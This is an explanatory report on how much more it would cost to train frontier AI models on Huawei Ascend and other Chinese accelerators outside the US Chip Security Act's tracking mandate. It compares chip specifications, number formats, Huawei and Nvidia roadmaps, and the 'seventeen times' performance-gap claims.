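# The cost of training frontier AI models on Huawei Ascend and other chips outside US governance mandates

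## What is an uncovered accelerator, and what does "cost penalty" mean?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia, an American company. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, sells a rival line called Ascend. Developers train their most capable systems, called frontier models, on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips working together for weeks or months. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators may go to China, but smugglers have moved restricted ones there. Congress is now close to also requiring that exported AI chips carry, or be subject to, some means of checking their location.

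A governance mandate binds only the chips that US law can reach in practice. Huawei has no reason to build an American location check into its Ascend chips, so a developer who wanted to avoid monitoring could train on those instead. This would cost more, because Chinese chips are weaker and harder to get in bulk. A mandate that is cheap to avoid mainly constrains developers who had no objection to it, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the size of that extra cost.

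### What limits a training run

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The developer feeds in a batch of text, and the model predicts each next word or piece of a word. The software measures the error, works backwards through the model's layers to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. This cycle repeats many times. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and thousands of these multiplications can run at once, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic circuits finishes much sooner than a general-purpose processor.

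The usual unit of speed is the PFLOPS, a thousand trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, peaks at about one PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, which is large but no longer the largest, would take one H100 more than 3,000 years and a hundred thousand H100s eleven and a half days. Real runs take considerably longer.

A chip's speed depends first on the number format, which can be 16 bits (BF16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4). If the chip has circuits for the narrower format, each halving roughly doubles the operations it can do per second. It also halves the memory each number takes up and the data that must be moved. Narrower formats are less precise, however, and training makes tiny adjustments to the parameters that can be lost to rounding. Developers therefore usually keep a copy of the parameters in a wider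 format and do most of the multiplication in BF16 or FP8. FP4 is used mainly for running models after training. A quoted speed is of little use without its format, because comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's BF16 speed overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of about four.

A chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, measured in terabytes a second (TB/s), which limits how fast data reaches the arithmetic circuits. The chip stores parameters and intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A chip with one PFLOPS of arithmetic and 3 TB/s of bandwidth has to do about 330 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its circuits busy. Large grid multiplications reuse each number often enough to do this, but text generation, in which the model produces one word at a time, does not. This affects training too,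 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the software adjusts it according to their scores.

Training also depends on the links between chips. No single chip can train a frontier model, so software splits the model and the data across thousands of them. The chips exchange partial results several times in each cycle, and those that finish early wait for the last. Connections are fastest within a group called a scale-up domain, which may be a server, a rack or something larger. Traffic between these groups goes over a slower network. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them and sends more of its traffic over the slower network.

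Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a real training run achieves. Waiting for memory and other chips, inefficient software, and hardware failures all reduce it. At 40% utilisation, the eleven and a half days above become 29.

Analysts often count different chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. This is useful for national totals, but the result depends on the number format used. It also leaves out memory, links between chips and utilisation, so two chips rated 0.5 may not match one H100 in a large training run.

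### The Chip Security Act

The mandate nearest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The most detailed recent wording is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House's annual defence bill in late June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that a company exports, ships from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the department names.

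Four kinds of mechanism would qualify. Inspectors can periodically count the chips at the buyer's approved site. A company headquartered in the United States, or another that the department considers reliable, can attest that it can account for every chip, as long as it keeps the chips under its continuous control. The chip can respond to location signals. Or the department can accept another method that shows "with significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

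Location signals, which the draft calls "ping-based", rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the chip's secret key and signing replies somewhere else.

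Commerce chooses among the four options and may choose differently for different regions and companies. The mandate is usually called "location verification", but that name is loose because the department could comply with the Act without requiring chips to report their location. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out what seems to be a real weakness in the inspection option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, so a holder who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman was reading the version that a House committee approved in March. The June version is weaker on one point, since the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks to Commerce, which the March version required.

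The first draft, in May 2025, gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement, and later drafts give it a year. For illustration, the table assumes that the president signs the June wording at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days after enactment | late September 2027 |
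| Commerce issues the final rule; the basic duty begins | 1 year after enactment | end of 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | end of 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after that assessment | end of 2030 |

The department could move faster than these limits, and the last step is optional. The draft leaves open what the stronger mechanisms might be, but it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or anything that would hinder a chip's performance, such as a remote kill switch or a lock that stops the chip working outside a set area.

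The Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on FastDemocracy, a legislative tracker. Its supporters then began trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. By November, the Senate's version contained all three, and the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December, Eastland reported in *Business Standard*, citing people familiar with the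 talks.

Those people expected the finished package within days and said that the three bills had changed little. Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it. Neither chamber had voted on it by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this year's will probably pass too, though it has been unusually contentious. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran.

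### Nvidia's own tracking tool

Whether chip tracking works was in dispute until recently. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act and so has an interest in the claim, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed the interview, noted that nobody at Nvidia had put this in writing.

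Nvidia soon proved him at least partly right. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some "neoclouds", firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for use in Commerce Department audits. The tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, a number that a single very large AI cluster can hold.

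The tool is a small open-source program on each server that reads operating data without altering anything and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works on Nvidia's three latest chip generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and on the newer two it can also confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine. It estimates location partly from communication delay, much as the draft Act's pings would. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cited an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not to identify a building.

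Nvidia has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for a provider that fails to comply. For now, Fleet Intelligence is a condition of sale set by Nvidia. It would become part of a governance mandate only if Commerce accepted it as one of the mechanisms under the Act.

### Which chips fall outside

An accelerator is covered if a governance mandate applies to it and uncovered if none does. The June draft covers products in a few US export-control classes, chiefly 3A090 (advanced AI chips) and 4A090 (computers that contain them), and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It limits the list to products for data centres, which leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and network switches.

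Huawei's Ascend chips are the main uncovered accelerators. Other Chinese firms, including Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu, also sell their own designs. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910-series chips anywhere could breach US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. On that basis, a lawyer could argue that an Ascend shipped from China to Malaysia is also a covered product and needs a security mechanism. Nobody expects Huawei to add one, and the US government has few ways to make it do so. A chip therefore counts as uncovered here if US mandates don't bind it in practice, even if a court might find that they legally apply.

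A second group is chips already abroad when the requirement begins. The requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands within a foreign country, so a GPU that reached a data centre in Johor in 2025 would escape it, at least until someone moves or resells it. The draft lets Commerce verify the location of chips that have already left the country, so a determined department might be able to cover some of them. These older chips lose value each year as faster ones appear, while the supply of Chinese chips can grow.

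The draft also exempts covered chips inside the United States from location checks, so only developers who train abroad might switch to uncovered chips to avoid the checks.

To address uncovered chips, the Act requires Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are with American ones. It also lets Commerce waive the whole mandate if three conditions hold: the mandate unduly burdens US competitiveness, it is inconsistent with national security, and existing export-control powers have failed to deal with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The cost of switching to uncovered chips therefore affects whether the mandate stays in force as well as how effective it is, since Commerce could waive it if Chinese chips become good and plentiful.

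### The cost penalty

The cost penalty is a ratio:

cost penalty = cost of a training run on uncovered chips ÷ cost of the same run on covered chips

A penalty of 1 means that switching is free, and a penalty of 3 means that the run costs three times as much. "The same run" means the same model and data and the same number of useful operations. The cost on either side comes from three quantities:

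cost of a run = operations needed ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × cost per chip-second

The last term covers buying the chip and its share of the servers, network and building, spread over its working life, plus electricity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an uncovered chip has half the peak speed of a covered one, costs 60% as much per second, and runs at 30% utilisation against the other's 40%. Its useful speed is then 0.5 × 30/40, or 0.375 times the covered chip's. The penalty is 0.6 ÷ 0.375, or 1.6, so the training run costs 60% more even though the chip costs 40% less per second.

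The policy debate often treats performance gaps as cost gaps. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, quoted the former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. Even if he is right, a fivefold performance gap does not imply a fivefold cost penalty. Five weak chips at a fifth of the price each would cost the same as one strong chip, and the penalty would come entirely from extra electricity, extra network equipment and lost utilisation. The cost penalty also does not measure delay, so a training run could have a modest penalty and still finish too late to matter.

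The price gap depends on who is buying. American and Gulf developers can buy covered chips at near list price, but Chinese developers mostly cannot buy the best ones legally. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the US list price. If hardware were the only cost, doubling the price of the covered chip would cut the penalty in the invented example from 1.6 to 0.8, making the uncovered chip cheaper to train on. Using American prices therefore overstates the penalty for a Chinese laboratory, perhaps by a lot.

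The cost penalty does not measure scarcity. Huawei could sell Ascends at a price that implied a low penalty and still have too few for a frontier run, because Chinese factories can make only so many working chips and get only so much HBM. A developer would then be unable to start its next run at any price until more chips arrived or another customer gave some up. Quoted prices will only partly reflect the shortage, since Huawei and the Chinese authorities may ration chips among favoured buyers instead of letting the price rise. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence of how many developers could switch.

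The mandate also burdens covered chips, and people sometimes count that burden as part of the penalty. The financial burden looks small. Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* notes that Fleet Intelligence is free, and the draft Act does not call for new hardware. If compliance added 1% to the cost of a covered run, the penalty in the example would fall from 1.6 to about 1.58. The more serious objections concern security and secrecy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on these chips. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. A cloud company in Frankfurt might find that inconvenient, but a developer hiding a training run or holding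 smuggled chips could lose the hardware, and would accept a penalty far higher than 1.6 to avoid that.

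## How far behind Nvidia are Chinese chips on paper?

Peak speed is the easiest term in the cost formula to find because chipmakers advertise it, but it is also easy to misread. Huawei and Nvidia quote speeds for several number formats, and the gap between the companies depends on the format and the chips compared. Huawei's newest chip has 40 to 50% of the FP8 speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100, and about a twentieth of the FP8 speed of Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip.

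### Specifications

The table gives peak speeds in PFLOPS, memory in gigabytes (GB) and memory bandwidth in TB/s. Link speed is the rate, in TB/s, at which a chip can exchange data with others in its scale-up domain, counting both directions. "None" means the chip has no circuits for that format and must use a wider one.

| Chip | Year | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
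|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | none | none | 64 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.80–0.92 | 1.56–1.78 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 0.43 | 0.80–1.0 | 1.56–2.0 | 96–144 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
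| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2.25 | about 4.5 | about 10 | 192 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 |

Many of the figures for the older chips come from Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and data going into AI. The FP8 speeds of the B200 and B300 are estimates, set at twice the BF16 speed because that is the ratio on the H100. Nvidia lists 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin. It announced 22 TB/s at launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

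The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that use the same processor. Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", when a model reads its prompt, and the 950DT for training and "decode", when a model writes its answer. In the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for both.

The products are somewhat slower than the roadmap. *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes that cites Huawei's whitepaper, lists two grades of the 950PR, one with 32 cores and 0.92 PFLOPS in FP8 and one with 28 cores and 0.80. Chipmakers often switch off faulty cores and sell the result as a lower grade, and Huawei may be doing the same. Huawei uses the 28-core grade in its Atlas 350 card, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) lists at 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei also lists a server with eight 950DTs, the Atlas 650E, at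 3.40 PFLOPS in BF16 and 6.43 in FP8. Each chip in that server therefore runs at the same speeds as the 28-core grade, about 20% below the roadmap, and has 96 GB of memory, compared with the 144 GB that Xu announced.

### The gap by number format

A 2026 Epoch AI comparison of Nvidia and Huawei puts the gap at 6.75 times, dividing the B300's 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4 by the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. That ratio applies only to FP4 and uses the speed on Huawei's roadmap. The next table shows each Nvidia chip's figure divided by that of the 950DT as Huawei sells it in the Atlas 650E.

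| Multiple of the 950DT | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 speed | 2.3 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| FP8 speed | 2.5 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| FP4 speed | 1.3 (in FP8) | 8.7 | 22.4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Link speed | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With Huawei's roadmap speeds instead, the FP8 row would read 2.0, 5.0 and 17.5, and the FP4 row 1.0, 6.75 and 17.5.

Huawei's fastest chip for BF16 training is still the older 910C, which does 0.75 PFLOPS against 0.43 for the 950DT. In BF16, the H100 is only 1.3 times as fast as the 910C, the B300 3.3 times and Rubin 5.3 times. The 950 series added FP8, but the gain is modest. The 950DT does 0.80 to 1.0 PFLOPS in FP8, while the 910C has to do the same work in BF16 at 0.75.

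Rubin's lead is much larger in FP8 than in BF16. It runs at 4 PFLOPS in BF16 and 17.5 in FP8, whereas most chips roughly double their speed in FP8. The area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so a designer can give up some 16-bit capacity to fit in a lot of 8-bit capacity, as Nvidia seems to have done. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B300 in BF16 and 3.5 times as fast in FP8, so a developer who stays with BF16 gains rather little from the newest American chip.

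Huawei compares much better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth and link speed. The 950DT has more memory bandwidth than an H100 and half as much as a B300. Its link speed is slightly higher than the B300's, although fast links on each chip do not guarantee a fast network of several thousand chips.

The right Nvidia chip to compare with depends on what the developer could otherwise buy. A company building a data centre in the Gulf would choose between the B300 and Rubin. A Chinese laboratory's best legal option may be the H200, because the Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would approve H200 sales to China. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, criticises that decision. The 950DT is 2 to 2.5 times slower than the H200 in FP8 and has about 80% of its memory bandwidth. This gap is less than half as large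 as the one for the Gulf company.

### Which formats pre-training uses

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. It is mostly arithmetic, so the choice of number format matters a lot.

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, some bits for its rough size (the exponent) and some for its digits (the fraction). BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. A common FP8 layout has four and three, which leaves only eight steps between one power of two and the next. The usual FP4 layout has two and one, so it can represent only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software keeps a wider master copy of the parameters and also gives each small group of these numbers its own scaling factor.

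BF16 was the usual training format until a few years ago. In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used FP8 for most of the multiplication in training its V3 model on Nvidia chips, and FP8 has since become common. Pre-training in FP4 is newer. Nvidia's researchers reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model pre-trained in the company's 4-bit format matched one pre-trained in FP8, but frontier models are far larger. Nvidia lists a separate FP4 speed for training on Rubin, 35 PFLOPS against 50 for running finished models, so it clearly expects customers to try training in FP4. The leading laboratories seldom disclose their formats, so it is hard to know how many have pre-trained in FP4.

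FP8 is therefore the best single basis for estimating the cost penalty, and BF16 is a reasonable check for developers who are cautious about precision. In FP8, the B300 is 5 to 6 times as fast as the 950DT and 6.6 times as fast as the 910C, which has to use BF16.

If FP4 pre-training becomes routine and developers on Ascend adopt it too, the B300's lead over the 950DT would rise to a factor of between 6.75 and 8.7. The 950 has 4-bit circuits, so its hardware allows this. If software problems kept those developers on FP8, a B300 in FP4 would be 13.5 to 17 times as fast. Huawei is also promoting its own 8-bit format, HiF8. According to Xu, it has nearly the precision of FP16 at the speed of FP8, which would make 8-bit training safer if true.

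Training speed depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic. To stay busy in FP8, an H100 must do 600 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, a B300 about 625 and Rubin about 910. The 950DT needs only 200, because Huawei has paired a weak processor with a lot of bandwidth. Some of that bandwidth goes unused in pre-training, but it helps when the model generates text, as it does in reinforcement learning. In that phase the B300's advantage over the 950DT is closer to its twofold lead in bandwidth.

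The two phases can be combined with a simple weighted sum. Suppose that a training run on B300s spends 70% of its time limited by FP8 arithmetic and 30% limited by memory bandwidth (these shares are invented). On the same number of 950DTs, the arithmetic part takes 6.2 times as long and the memory part 2.0 times as long:

0.7 × 6.2 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 4.9

The run takes 4.9 times as long. With equal shares it would take 4.1 times as long, so the penalty on this particular chip shrinks as a developer relies more on reinforcement learning. The calculation ignores the network and software, which probably favour Nvidia.

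### Why the Ascend chips are slower

A chip's peak speed depends mainly on how many transistors it has, how fast they switch and how well the designer uses them. The number of transistors is density times area, and Huawei is behind on both.

SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's current processors, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with N+3, its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's processors, fits about 224 million with N3P, the process for Rubin. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, out of China. SMIC therefore has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slow and expensive. Its next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser. TSMC will improve too, and Epoch AI expects its lead to stay at roughly two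 to one through 2030.

Huawei also uses less silicon per chip than it did a year ago. The 910C has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but SMIC must make most of the 950's. When Huawei published its roadmap, McGuire noticed the drop in speed and suggested that Huawei was struggling to produce advanced chips in China.

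Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, have two dies close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, about 850 square millimetres. If Rubin's dies are similar, Rubin has about 2.1 times the 950's area and 2.0 times its transistor density, so about 4.2 times as many transistors. This estimate is rough, because real chips do not reach peak density everywhere. But Rubin is 9.4 times as fast as the 950DT in BF16 and about 20 times as fast in FP8, so the difference in transistor count leaves a factor of about 2 unexplained in BF16 and 4 to 5 in FP8.

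For the earlier comparison with the B300, Epoch AI lists the other factors as the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed, power and the paths that carry data to the circuits. Rubin gains a little more by moving its input and output circuits to separate dies, which frees space for arithmetic. Huawei instead used some of the 950's smaller area to support the way Nvidia's chips execute programs, so that developers can move their code across more easily. This lowers peak speed but may raise utilisation, and specification sheets can't show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

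The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, which may also be due to the type of memory it uses. Xu described this memory, called HiBL 1.0, as a cheaper kind of HBM, but Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM at all. In an image said to show the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the processor for HBM, which needs very short wires. The layout suggests something closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. At the start of 2026, Chinese firms could make LPDDR in quantity, while HBM was very scarce. Epoch AI compares the 950PR with Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same FP4 speed and bandwidth as the 950PR and is much cheaper than the B300.

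The 950PR's specifications suit pre-training better than Epoch AI's description might suggest. In FP8 it does about 570 operations per byte fetched from memory, close to the H100's 600. It has roughly half the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and more memory, so memory should not limit it in pre-training any more than it limits an H100. The 950PR is less suited to reinforcement learning because it has a fifth or less of the B300's memory bandwidth. In the invented run above, it would take about 6 times as long as the B300, compared with 4.9 times for the 950DT. The 950PR will probably make up around half of Huawei's output in 2026.

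### Huawei's roadmap and Nvidia's

In September 2025, Xu planned to release the next generation, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. A year later, Huawei moved the release of the training version, the 960DT, three quarters earlier (*Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, 2026). The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, and Huawei describes the 980's as preliminary.

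| Chip | Planned for | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 | 8 |

The revision raised the 970's FP4 target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS but cut its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6. From the 960PR onwards, Huawei's chips run FP4 about four times as fast as FP8, compared with twice as fast on the 950. The extra FP4 speed is mainly useful for running finished models, so FP4 comparisons overstate how quickly Huawei is catching up in training.

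Huawei's 970 would reach 3.6 PFLOPS in FP8 in 2028, below the 4.5 that Nvidia's B200 reached in 2024. Epoch AI drew the same conclusion from the older roadmap and estimated that Huawei would stay about four years behind until the end of the decade. The 980, due in 2029, would have about 40% of Rubin's FP8 speed. Huawei would lag less in memory bandwidth. The 960DT's 9.6 TB/s would exceed the B300's 8 TB/s less than two years after the B300 came out, but would be half of Rubin's.

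Huawei may not be able to do all this. The 950 and 960 both use SMIC's N+3 process, and the 970 will probably use N+4, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Either change makes manufacturing faults more likely or more costly. The 950PR did arrive on schedule, though. In September, Huawei said that tests of the 950DT had gone well and that it expected many Chinese developers to begin training on the chip in 2027. It also admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China.

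Nvidia's next steps are also uncertain. Epoch AI cites reports that dense racks of Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, have been delayed to 2028. It expects Rubin Ultra to be one to two times as fast as Rubin in FP4, with a central guess of 38 PFLOPS. Nvidia may give the chip less memory than first planned because of a global HBM shortage. The next generation, Feynman, should also begin shipping in 2028. It will be made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process and will reportedly stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another.

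Huawei's long-term plan is to stack circuits too, with a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split a block of circuits between two dies and bond the dies so that their copper pads touch. Signals that would otherwise travel along a wire across one die can then take a short vertical path to the other. More transistors fit above each square millimetre of the package, and the shorter wires let the chip run faster or use less power.

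Huawei is trying this first on its Kirin phone processors. For the 2026 Kirin, it reports 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, up from 155 million, and either 41% less power or a 13% higher peak clock speed, depending on the chip's settings. Huawei aims to reach 400 million in 2031, about the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

The first Ascend with stacked logic will be the 990, in 2030. A phone chip is an easy place to start because it draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and heat is harder to remove from stacked layers. Arithmetic capacity also grows with a die's area, while the connections to memory sit along its edges, so doubling each side of a die gives four times the arithmetic but only twice the room for memory connections. Stacking more logic in the same footprint widens that gap. Huawei hopes eventually to put memory directly on top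 of the processor, which would let bandwidth grow with area.

Nvidia would be two years ahead of Huawei if its Feynman chip arrives on time with stacked circuits. Epoch AI estimates that Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for Huawei's 2028 Ascend chips. Nvidia's transistor density, now about twice Huawei's, would then be nearly four times as high until Huawei releases its own stacked accelerators.

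### Where "seventeen times" comes from

In two forecasts, Nvidia's lead grows to about 17 times by 2027. FDD Action quoted McGuire's, from December 2025. In Epoch AI's, from 2026, the lead starts at about seven times and reaches 17.5. The two forecasts seem to measure different things, so their similar figures may not confirm each other.

Epoch AI's figure is Rubin's FP4 training speed divided by the Ascend 950's roadmap speed, or 35 ÷ 2. The ratio is the same in FP8, where Rubin's speed is 17.5 PFLOPS and the 950's is 1. In BF16, the gap is 8 to 9 times against the 950 and 5.3 times against the 910C. The gap is wider in FP8 and FP4 because Nvidia has favoured formats of 8 bits and fewer. A developer who trains in FP8 would face the full gap, and one who trains in BF16 would face a third to a half of it.

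McGuire measured total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, using whichever number format gives the highest result. Multiplying by the number of bits is meant to make formats comparable, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the width scores the same. This doesn't work when a chip is disproportionately fast in one format.

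Rubin has a TPP of 64,000 in BF16 (4,000 × 16), 140,000 in FP8, and 200,000 in FP4, based on its speed of 50 PFLOPS for running finished models. The 910C has about 12,000 in BF16. Dividing 200,000 by 12,000 gives about 16.6, which is probably how McGuire got seventeen. The ratio is about 11.6 with Rubin's FP8 speed and 5.3 with its BF16 speed. McGuire's figure therefore largely reflects FP4, and compares an inference speed for Nvidia with a 16-bit speed for Huawei. It is a fair summary of how much more capable Rubin is at its best, but it overstates the difference in a pre-training run.

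Huawei's change of schedule also affects both forecasts. If the 960DT appears early in 2027 with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, Rubin's lead over Huawei's best chip will fall to 8.75 times in either format, and Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 will have been true for only a few months. This assumes that Huawei keeps to its dates and that the chip meets its specification, although the 950 fell short of its own by 8 to 20%. Chips also take time to become widely available after launch. McGuire assumed that a chip due at the end of 2027 would be widely available only in 2028, and by similar reasoning many developers would still be buying 950s for most of 2027. For them, Rubin's FP8 lead would remain 17.5 times on the roadmap figures, or nearly 22 times on those of the Atlas 650E.

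### Other Chinese designs

Huawei has several domestic rivals, and two of their chips are worth comparing with the Ascends. Speeds are again peak PFLOPS in BF16 or the equivalent 16-bit format.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | on sale by 2025 | about 0.25 | – | – |
| Biren BR100 | 2022 | 1.02 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.75 | 128 | 3.2 |
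| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 0.43 | 96–144 | 4.0 |

Cambricon is probably the best known of Huawei's Chinese rivals. McGuire rates its Siyuan 590 at 80% of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that reaches 0.31 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. That makes the Siyuan 590 about a third as fast as Huawei's 910C, so it would need a much lower price to compete for training.

On paper, the BR100 from the Shanghai company Biren was slightly faster than the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), and it remains faster in that format than any Ascend chip on sale. Blablová and Rahman note that Biren never made it in large quantities, because export restrictions cut off its supply from TSMC. Its memory was also small and slow for such a fast processor, with half the H100's bandwidth. The BR100 dates from 2022, and its BF16 lead over Huawei's newest chip suggests that manufacturing limits Chinese accelerators more than design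 does.

Baidu's Kunlun, Alibaba's T-Head, Moore Threads and Hygon also sell accelerators. Blablová and Rahman's list of the leading Chinese chip in each year from 2019 to 2025 contains only Huawei and Biren chips, and both Epoch AI and McGuire use Huawei to represent what China can build. This is decent evidence that no rival had a better training chip by mid-2025, but weaker evidence for the end of 2026. The Ascend 950 does less than half a PFLOPS in BF16, so a competitor could pass it in that format with an unremarkable chip, but it would also have to match the 950DT's 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and its FP8 circuits.

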